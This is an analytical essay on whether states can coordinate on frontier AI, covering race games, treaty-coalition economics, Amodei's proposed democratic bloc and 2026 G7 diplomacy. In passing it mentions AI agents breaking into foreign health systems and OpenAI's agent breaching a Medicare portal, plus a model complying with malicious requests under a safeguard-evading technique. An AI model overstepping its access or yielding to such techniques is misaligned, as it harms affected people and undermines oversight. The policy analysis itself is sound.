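In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a model that can produce either game, in which two states each choose to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and, in a winner-take-all race, the loser gets 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which harms each state by an amount *C*. The 15 percent is the team's estimate, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

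For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Each state's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the rival pauses, race if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

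The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is an assurance game. A government leaves the prisoner's dilemma once it considers a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, which is not a high threshold if the catastrophe might be human extinction. The threshold is lower if losing is tolerable, falling to about 0.8 when the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize. This is one reason it matters when President Trump says, as quoted by The New Indian Express, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

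When one state is well ahead, the model has another possible outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's essay assumes this case but proposes the wrong remedy, chip controls, because in the model the laggard stops only when it fears a catastrophe more. That is correct about the laggard, but chip controls can still lower the risk by widening the lead. Suppose *C* = 2 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides chose the same policy. The laggard races, wins about 38 percent of the time, and so causes a catastrophe with a probability of almost 6 percent. If chip controls raised the leader's 88 percent to 98 percent, the laggard would still race, but the risk would fall to about 1 percent.

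I would not put much weight on the exact figures, and nor should a government.

In the model, a state that pauses can still win the race, and any such win is safe, so "pausing" means slow and perfectly safe development. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *C* is also hard to estimate, and anyone who wants a pause can justify it by assuming a large enough catastrophe.

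The answer probably differs by rule. No government gains much when its companies' AI agents break into foreign health systems, so rules on monitoring agents and warning victims look like an assurance game or an even easier problem. A limit on the most capable models is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, at least for governments that expect the winner to dominate.

Sharing information can also increase risk. Roussel and colleagues cite an early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. Evidence that a rival is keeping its promises builds trust, but news that it is about to catch up may reduce trust.

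### Objections to common rules

Governments may set rules before they understand the problem, and an international agreement is harder to amend than a national law. Amodei himself thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up is still mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington notes that Anthropic's tests suggested faster progress with its recent models, while independent tests by the research organization Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

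IFP suggests an "if-then" approach, in which governments define dangerous kinds of automated research in advance and act only if developers cross a threshold. Developers would then move staff and compute to safety work or to new uses of existing models. This answers most of the objection to preparing early, but it helps little if nobody can agree on the thresholds. The objection also remains strong against detailed technical limits that are hard to change.

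Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. If every model above some capability needs a certificate, companies that already have one gain an advantage over newcomers. Karpf doubts that Amodei's embedded evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them, whereas evaluators who work beside much better-paid Anthropic staff may end up applying for jobs there.

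The best answer to concerns about industry capture is for governments to employ the evaluators and apply the strictest duties only to frontier models, which small companies do not build. Industry influence can also work against regulation. According to a column in The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI persuaded Trump in August to drop a proposed self-regulatory body by arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. Capture is a serious objection to letting companies write the rules and supply the staff, but it applies to national regulation as much as to international coordination. International coordination adds the risk that leading countries entrench themselves. The same column points out that any tool for slowing China would also slow India.

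Common rules make it harder for countries to learn from each other's approaches. The EU has a detailed AI law and Australia is still writing one, so Australia can copy what works. If all countries adopted the same bad rule, they would have nothing to compare it with. An agreement can avoid some of this by requiring a result, such as a warning to victims within 72 hours, and letting each country choose the method. For AI in schools or hiring, the case for separate experiments seems stronger than the case for common rules. The case for experiments is much weaker for dangerous open-weight models, because people in other countries would suffer from a failed experiment without having agreed to it.

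Some critics fear that a body able to stop AI development anywhere would have too much power, and might use that power to protect the governments that run it. thezvi too quickly dismisses people who see tyranny in any international deal, since checking compute may require governments to watch who trains what. IFP takes the worry more seriously and advises against creating regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. It also warns that power could become concentrated without coordination, if one company automates its research and keeps to itself models far better than anyone else can use. The fear of too much power is a strong objection to a permanent world licensing agency but a weak one to a shared incident register.

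The hardest objection to answer is that only honest parties would comply with limits on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. A limit on how fast AI improves itself, which Amodei compares to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, is especially difficult to verify. As The New Indian Express observes, satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

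Imperfect verification can still deter cheating, though, if it detects violations quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state's decision to break an agreement and gives keeping it a value of 1. Suppose winning a race is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth 0. If the other side notices quickly, the cheating state may win only half of the races that avoid catastrophe, so cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than the value of keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises the cheating state's chance of winning to 80 percent, cheating is worth 1.44, and the state does better by breaking the agreement.

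Detection therefore has to be fast enough to stop a country that cheats from building a large lead. No one has shown that AI research in a hidden data centre can be detected that quickly, and IFP wants the US government to fund the technology needed to do it. For now, the objection defeats a strict, trust-based limit on frontier research, but not rules whose violations other countries can see.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

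Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. A state that fears a rival's AI project, either because the rival might lose control of it or because the rival might succeed, can sabotage the project. It could start with spying, then bribe insiders or hack the training process, then openly attack cooling and power systems, and fire missiles as a last resort. A government that expects this would not bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

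In the prisoner's dilemma above, sabotage is a penalty the other player imposes. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it is hard to avoid because moving a data centre underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence promising in some circumstances, especially if a catastrophe seems close. But they warn that it could lead to military escalation and would probably only delay advanced AI. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

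Deterrence also requires agreement between rivals. To keep it stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, to refrain from fortifying data centres, and to accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Rivals would have to negotiate most of these measures, though the proposal makes agreements easier to enforce.

Threatening to sabotage a bid for superintelligence also addresses only part of the problem. It would not have stopped an agent from straying into the Medicare portal, and Australia could not realistically have threatened American data centres in response. Nor does it deter terrorists, because they have no data centres to sabotage. To counter terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states track AI chips, stop smuggling and protect the trained parameters of dangerous models from theft, but a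 smuggler can get around those measures through any country that does not take part.

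## How does the number of members change what an agreement can do?

When many countries are involved, a state can stay outside and free-ride on an agreement among the others. The two-player games above leave out this option.

### Why voluntary agreements tend to stay small

Most of the theory comes from economists who study pollution treaties. No third party can enforce such a treaty, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which agreements countries would keep anyway. In both of his models, a treaty achieved little when many countries shared the resource.

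In a simplified case, 20 identical states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 10 units of benefit, but every state, including that one, gains 3 units from the extra safety. No state would restrain its developers alone, because it would lose 10 and gain only 3. If all 20 did it, each would gain 20 × 3 − 10 = 50.

If *s* states form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members as a group, restraint gives each member 3*s* − 10. The coalition restrains only if this is at least zero, which requires four or more members.

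Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if no member wants to leave (internal stability) and no outsider wants to join (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 paper on price-fixing cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Who wants to move? |
|---|---|---|---|
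| 3 | 0 (no restraint) | 0 | An outsider, which gets 2 by joining |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | Nobody |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | A member, which gets 12 by leaving |
| 20 | 50 | – | A member, which gets 57 by leaving |

A member of the four-state coalition stays because the other three would stop exercising restraint if it left. An outsider stays out because joining would cut its payoff from 12 to 5. So four is the only stable size for a coalition whose members exercise restraint, and the total payoff for all states is 200 out of a possible 1,000.

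The coalition would still have four members if there were 200 states. It also shrinks as restraint becomes more valuable. If each state's restraint were worth 6 to every state, two states would be enough to make it worthwhile and a third would stay out. If it were worth only 0.6, 17 states would join, but even full cooperation would leave each state only 2 better off. A large membership can therefore be a sign that there was little to gain from cooperating.

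In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls this the small coalition paradox. In his version, members agree on a carbon price. As more countries join, the price rises and so does the temptation to leave. Ten identical countries end up in five pairs, with an average carbon price twice what they would choose separately but only a fifth of the efficient level. He also cites Barrett's later review, which found that very few real treaties on global public goods got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway. The successful ones used penalties in areas outside the treaty's subject, such as trade.

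One possible answer is a treaty that takes effect only when all 20 states have ratified it. Each state would then sign, because it would get 50 with the treaty and 0 without it. But once 19 have ratified, they would get 47 each by going ahead without the last state, so that state can refuse to ratify, expecting them to proceed anyway, and get 57. The threat to abandon the treaty is more believable if the treaty would be nearly useless without the missing state, as a treaty on frontier models would be without the United States or China.

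AI also differs from pollution in that an outsider may overtake the members while they hold back. If each member lost half a point for every state that keeps racing, a four-state coalition would leave its members with −6 each, and the smallest coalition worth forming would have six members. Rivalry makes a small bloc harder to start, so any bloc that does form has to be somewhat larger.

### Clubs with a members-only benefit

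A members-only benefit worth *v* to each state changes this calculation. A state that leaves the full agreement saves 10 but loses *v* and the 3 it gets from its own restraint, so it has no reason to leave if 3 + *v* is at least 10. A benefit of 7 is therefore just enough to sustain universal membership.

A penalty of 7 on outsiders would have the same effect as a benefit of 7 for each member, and may cost less. If someone has to fund the benefit, it costs 140 for 20 members, but if the penalty persuades every state to join, members never have to impose it.

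Nordhaus proposes such a penalty for a climate club. Members would keep their domestic carbon prices above an agreed minimum, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would attract high participation for target carbon prices up to $50 per ton. He finds that without penalties, the only stable coalitions are those that cut emissions very little.

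The club has to be able to exclude or penalize outsiders without doing much harm to its own members. This is a strong assumption for AI. When the US government cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had to cut off Americans too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts the assumption even for climate clubs, because strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

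The benefit may also grow as more states join, since a tariff hurts outsiders more when the club is a larger market. Suppose *v* is 0.4 for each fellow member. Each state in the full agreement then gets 7.6, which is enough to keep everyone in. But a state that joined a club of four would get only 1.6, and no outsider would gain by joining until the club had 18 members. The full agreement could last if everyone entered together, but it could not be built one state at a time. Nordhaus designs his club from the top down for this sort of reason. Its rules aim for wide participation from the start, and countries then decide whether to join. A small bloc can avoid the problem if its founders already control something that others need, such as advanced chips.

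*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews two sets of incentives that researchers have proposed to get states to join an agreement. In one, an international body would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. In the other, members would pool money and talent in a joint AI laboratory. The laboratory could reserve its commercial products for members, but its safety research would protect people best if everyone could use it, in which case states would not have to join to benefit from it.

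Frontier states are probably the hardest to attract. If one of them loses 40 instead of 10 through restraint, it needs a benefit of 37 to stay in the agreement. A trade privilege that attracts many countries without advanced developers may do little to persuade the two whose participation matters most.

### Weakest-link and best-shot problems

In the 20-state case, each state's restraint adds the same amount to everyone's safety. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two kinds of protection that don't add up this way. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only the smallest contribution, while under the best-shot rule everyone gets the largest. For example, if one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to keep AI agents within their instructions, a second laboratory adds little by finding it again.

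In a weakest-link problem, a state that does less than the others lowers its own protection as well as theirs, so it has little reason to free-ride. In a best-shot problem, each state hopes that another will contribute. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which players contributed one after another. Free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

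For best-shot problems, the number of members hardly matters, as long as someone can afford the work. One rich state or a small group could fund the research and give away the results. However, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, so a government may not want to share it.

Weakest-link problems need wide participation, but agreement may be easier to reach. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that self-enforcing arrangements can increase cooperation even in "weaker-link" cases, where low contributions matter most but higher ones still help. But that analysis starts with identical states. A poor country may be unable to match the others' contributions, and a government that cares less about the danger may not try.

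Few AI risks follow a strict weakest-link rule, because nobody knows in advance which country will have an accident. Suppose each of 20 states has an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding a disaster over some period, and a disaster in any one of them would harm them all. The chance that all 20 avoid disaster is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

A bloc of ten states could adopt strict rules that raise each member's chance to 99 percent, or all 20 states could adopt weaker rules that raise every state's chance to 97 percent. The better choice depends on where the danger is.

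| Chance that no disaster happens | Danger spread evenly | Ten states host nearly all the danger |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 36% | 59% |
| Ten states rise to 99% | 54% | 90% |
| All states reach at least 97% | 54% | 73% |

In the first column, ten cuts of four percentage points do about as much as 20 cuts of two points. In the second column, the ten safer states start at 99.9 percent and have almost no risk left to cut, so the bloc does much better.

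But the bloc has to contain the right ten states. If the ten safe ones formed it, even perfect rules would raise the overall chance only from 59 to 60 percent. Shared values are a poor guide to choosing members, since a government's commitment to democracy is a weak predictor of how many dangerous AI projects it hosts.

The second column seems to fit failures of frontier agents better, because the known cases started with a few developers. Misuse of open-weight models is closer to the first column, since an attacker can run a copy anywhere. Even for such misuse, states are not equally risky, and one very careless state can matter more than all the others. If that state has only a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the overall chance cannot exceed 50 percent, however careful the other 19 are.

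The independence assumption is also doubtful, because developers use similar methods and may share blind spots. If the 20 states always failed or succeeded together, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 95 percent instead of 36, and the number of members would matter less than whether anyone found the shared flaw.

Strict rules can also push dangerous work into other countries. In the second column, if developers leave the bloc and lower each outsider's chance from 99.9 to 98 percent, the overall chance falls from 90 to 74 percent, almost the same as under the weaker rules for everyone. Data centres, chips and staff are all hard to relocate, and I know of no measurement of how readily frontier developers would move. But a bloc should probably not assume its rules have no effect outside it.

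### Do more members mean weaker rules?

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) studied how admission standards and the order in which members join shape an agreement. They concluded that large agreements that started with few members tend to reach deeper cooperation than those that started with many.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses an example to illustrate the argument that broader membership makes an agreement weaker. Eleven states are lined up from the one that wants to pollute least to the one that wants to pollute most, and members vote on a single level for everyone. If all 11 join, the sixth state is in the middle and gets its preferred level. If only the first five join, the third state is in the middle, so the rule is stricter.

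A stricter rule among fewer states may still leave more pollution than a looser rule among more. Suppose 11 states want to emit 1 unit, 2 units, and so on up to 11, for a total of 66. The agreed level is a ceiling, so cleaner states stay below it. The five-state agreement cuts the total to 63, and the 11-state agreement cuts it to 51. Starting with five states leads to less pollution only if outsiders later accept the stricter ceiling. If all 11 states eventually did, the total would fall to 30. But if the founders admit a state before it wants something close to the strict rule, it may vote to loosen the rule.

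Some AI agreements have grown in stages. Natorski notes that by 2024, nine non-members had joined the 38 members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in adopting its AI recommendation. The Friends Group around the G7's Hiroshima process has 54 states and the EU. The newcomers accepted texts that a smaller group had already written, as Downs and his co-authors would advise. But both commitments are voluntary and easy to accept, so they are weak evidence that outsiders would later adopt a demanding rule.

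Gilligan argues that the trade-off arises because the earlier models require every member to adopt the same policy. In his own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. He compares two treaties among five states. Without a treaty, the first four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2.

| Emissions | Treaty with all five | Treaty without state 5 |
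|---|---|---|
| State 1, which proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| State 5 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Three of the other states cut more when the reluctant fifth state joins, because they benefit from its reduction and are willing to give up more in return. Letting them pollute more would not make the treaty more attractive to the fifth state, which mainly wants a generous limit for itself.

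State 5 would still rather stay out. Under Gilligan's formula, its payoff is −0.55 if the other four go ahead without it and −0.74 if it joins. It accepts only because refusing would block the treaty and force everyone to renegotiate. Gilligan acknowledges this limit. His result therefore counters the worry that reluctant members dilute the rules, but it doesn't resolve Barrett's question of why they would join.

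Gilligan's historical examples support the narrower point. The founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 trade treaty, did not keep out protectionist countries such as India, and members set different tariffs. The EU, by contrast, screened countries that wanted to join its monetary union, whose members share a single money supply. The GATT example fits his model imperfectly, because GATT members could withhold lower tariffs from outsiders, and he modelled only benefits that nobody can withhold.

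The few statistical comparisons of different agreements have found little sign of a trade-off between the number of members and the depth of cooperation when agreements form. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether one appears later, as new members join a body that decides by consensus. It studies the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, whose depth of cooperation is unusually easy to measure.

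Many AI rules need not become weaker as more states join. A duty to test frontier models can apply to every state because it requires nothing of most of them, and limits can differ by country, at least in principle. Guey and colleagues assume a trade-off between wide membership and strong rules when they describe China's approach to AI governance as accepting thin norms as "the price of breadth". That trade-off is more likely to appear when every state needs the same rule. A common format for incident reports is a fairly easy case. A ban on publishing dangerous open-weight models is harder, because an exemption for one reluctant state could defeat the purpose.

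### Unequal states

Barrett's result looks less discouraging if a few states have much more at stake. Suppose two of the 20 states are large, and each gains 8 instead of 3 whenever any state restrains itself. If both do so, each gains 16 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 6, and neither wants to leave because the other would then stop. They could also pay others to join. When a small state restrains itself, the two large states together gain 16 and the small state has a net loss of 7, so they could compensate it in full and still be 9 ahead.

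Economists use the term "privileged group" for states that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They also warn that great powers acting separately could make a race worse.

Nordhaus's model gives a rough sense of how much the concentration of world output matters. If countries differ only in size and act alone, the average carbon price as a fraction of the efficient price equals the sum of their squared shares of world output. This fraction is 5 percent for 20 equal countries and about 12 percent for the actual world economy. If two countries had 40 percent of output each and the other 18 shared the rest equally, it would be 32 percent. By analogy, a world with two dominant AI powers may be more cautious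 without a treaty than a world with 20 equal ones, but only if those two powers suffer most of the harm themselves and don't gain much by beating each other.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states' incentives to sign may also depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state. A leader that stops gives up its advantage. A laggard may welcome a freeze that prevents the leader from pulling away, or reject one that keeps it behind.

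That analysis assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It cites a 2023 statement on AI risk signed by leading AI figures from both the United States and China. But their signatures are weak evidence of how much their governments fear AI. If only one of two equally capable states expects a catastrophe, restraint is worth much more to that state than to the other.

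### Restraint that others cannot see

The calculations so far depend on states knowing which others are restraining themselves. In the four-state coalition, a member stays because the others would stop if it left. If it cheats in secret, the other three keep restraining themselves and it gets 9 instead of 2.

A members-only benefit, like the penalty in the two-player game, has to be larger if a state can cheat in secret. If the others catch a cheat with probability *q*, a state has no reason to cheat when *q* times the benefit *v* is at least 7. A 50 percent chance of detection therefore raises the minimum benefit from 7 to 14.

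*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names classified programmes and private companies as two places to hide cheating on an agreement. Researchers have proposed ways to monitor them, including Belfield's international AI agency and a "Global Compute Pause Button" from Ramiah and colleagues. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

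Even recent models of AI agreements tend to assume that this problem doesn't exist. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats joining, complying and restarting development as separate decisions, which is an improvement on a single choice to cooperate or not. But it assumes that any findings about compliance are public and truthful. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make agreement easier.

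Detection matters less if cheating brings little advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares types of agreement by how much each raises the first defector's chance of winning the race. The first to defect from an agreement based on verification may gain less because the other members could quickly start racing again too, although this ability to restart can also make the agreement look fragile.

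Some violations are also public by nature. A government could hide a training run in a military data centre, but it could not hide a company's release of an open-weight model that anyone can download. For a ban on such releases, *q* is close to 1, so a benefit not much above 7 would be enough.

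## What is the case for starting with a bloc?

A small group can make a demanding agreement work if it includes the states where most of the danger starts and has something valuable to withhold from everyone else. Supporters of a bloc think the democracies meet both conditions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Like-minded states trust each other enough to accept demanding rules, such as outside tests of their companies' models.
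2. Together they control the supply of advanced chips, which every frontier developer needs.
3. If members share chips and models among themselves and deny them to outsiders, other states have a reason to accept the rules.
4. Each new member makes the bloc a bigger market and a more useful partner, so it keeps growing.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives the fullest version. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against AI-enabled attacks and cooperate if AI causes mass unemployment. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression but would otherwise keep full authority over its own affairs.

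The safety rules would extend to other countries the ones Amodei wants for the United States. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Very few companies are that large, so most members would have no developers to test. Their main cost would be lost sales of chips and equipment to China.

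The coalition would start with the democracies that agree most closely and gradually admit less aligned countries that are willing to meet its standards. Amodei writes that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join." Even if that proves impossible, he thinks the coalition would leave democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments.

### Reducing risk and staying ahead

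Amodei's coalition has two aims, to reduce dangers that every country faces and to keep a lead over China. These aims often support each other, because a developer with a rival close behind has less time for testing, and a government with a comfortable lead can slow down more easily. But some decisions require choosing one aim over the other.

| Situation | To reduce shared risks | To keep the lead |
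|---|---|---|
| China accepts the safety rules and asks for chips | Sell them, because access is the reward for joining | Refuse, because chips would help China catch up |
| A member's developer finds a better way to control AI agents | Give it to every developer | Withhold it if it also makes models more capable |
| The bloc is a year ahead | Spend part of the year on safety work | Use the year to get further ahead |

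The first row describes the most serious problem. Denying chips to China can persuade it to accept safety rules only if it believes accepting them would get it the chips. Amodei's entry conditions also require an end to AI-powered repression, which Beijing would probably see as a demand to change how it governs. So the offer might attract India or Brazil, but it gives China little reason to restrain its developers.

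Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month before Amodei's essay, emphasizes the lead more. It describes two futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling and closes other gaps in its export controls. It also stops "distillation attacks", in which Chinese developers use fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI.

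In the second future, Washington leaves the gaps open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI across the developing world, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

Other outcomes are possible. The United States could gain a two-year lead and use none of that time for safety, or it could agree on limits with China while China is close behind. Anthropic gives reasons why a large lead would make good rules easier to achieve, but its plan does not commit the leader to using the time that way.

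The company also presents evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This evidence supports keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from those developers. But it is also a reason to want China in any agreement on misuse, because a bloc without it would exclude some of the least careful developers.

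### The lunch at Évian

Amodei had a chance to make his case to heads of government on 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models.

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) presents the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as making a single proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* separates them more carefully, relying partly on anonymous accounts given to CNBC:

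- **Amodei** wanted a US-led coalition to cooperate on access to frontier models, on trade in chips and components that excluded China, and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism.
- **Demis Hassabis**, who then ran Google DeepMind, also called for a US-led coalition. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes him as wanting a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.
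- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and give nations a place to cooperate.

Chris Lehane, Altman's head of global affairs, then told reporters that the forum would be for "the different democratic countries", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), although Altman's own wording could describe a universal arrangement. Lehane added that agreed standards could be a path to continued access to frontier models. This is the third step of the argument for a bloc, rewarding countries that accept the rules with access.

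Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that he compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The board monitors the world's financial system, and China has a seat on it, so the comparison does not fit a coalition that excludes China. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said the United States was leading China.

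The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the governments promised closer coordination at the lunch but agreed to nothing binding. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models. They also discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models.

Brookings calls the companies' proposal self-serving, because a single set of rules benefits companies that sell worldwide. It still advises the G7 to accept the offer, provided that civil society takes part and governments can enforce the result. Anthropic would also benefit from chip controls and action against distillation, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, so its estimates of the American lead need independent checks.

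### What governments did next

Since Évian, governments have made more progress on supply chains than on safety rules. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, began in December 2025 with the United States and five partners. By June it had 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

At the June summit, 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement commits them to favour growth over strict regulation. Amodei wants binding tests and a power to block models, so this bloc's approach to safety was almost the opposite of his.

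On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign a week later.

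Pax Silica includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies, while Canada, a G7 democracy, had not joined when Bean described it in June. Members seem to qualify more through what they can contribute, such as capital, energy or a place in the chip industry, than through shared values. That may be sensible for protecting supplies, but it undermines the claim that members will trust each other because they think alike.

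Pax Silica's growth is some evidence for the fourth step of the argument, because it shows that countries want to join a group that offers a place in the American supply chain. But critics call the initiative non-binding, so its growth is weak evidence of how many countries would accept mandatory model tests.

Safety plans have moved more slowly. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would evaluate models before their release. On 3 December, Solomon would not tell reporters whether governments had confirmed the plan, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

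*G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* describes an October meeting where the G7's digital ministers discussed faster reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risk. In November, France won support from governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for a text on independent evaluations and incident reports. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

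The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" in 2027. A coalition that starts in the G20 could be open to any member that accepts its rules, including China. That would make it quite different from Amodei's.

### What the existing instruments require

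Three older arrangements among like-minded states already deal with AI risks, and none of them can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its 11 actions include testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, reporting what a model can and cannot do, and protecting it from theft. Companies choose whether to follow the code. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' accounts of how they follow it, but it does not check them. The Next Web notes that the G7's work on AI has so far produced no enforceable regulation.

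The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but it was designed to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not to control frontier models. Parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to those values and give people a way to complain. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. By mid-2025 it had more than a dozen signatories but no ratifications.

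The convention's exemptions matter at least as much. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Governments must apply it to public bodies but can choose other measures for private companies. OpenAI's Medicare breach involved an internal agent at a private company, so even a ratified convention might not have covered it.

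The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government bodies that test models. It started in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU, and took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. Members run joint tests and compare their methods, which helps governments agree on how to interpret test results. The network cannot require developers to provide models.

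These instruments show that shared values alone have not produced demanding rules. The United States and the EU both belong to the G7 process and the testing network, yet they still disagree about whether AI companies need binding regulation at all. But hardly anyone had offered members chips or model access in return for accepting strict rules, so the weakness of these instruments does not prove that a bloc cannot agree on them.

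### Does the lead give enough leverage?

A coalition can use model access as a reward only while its models are much better than those outsiders can get elsewhere. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

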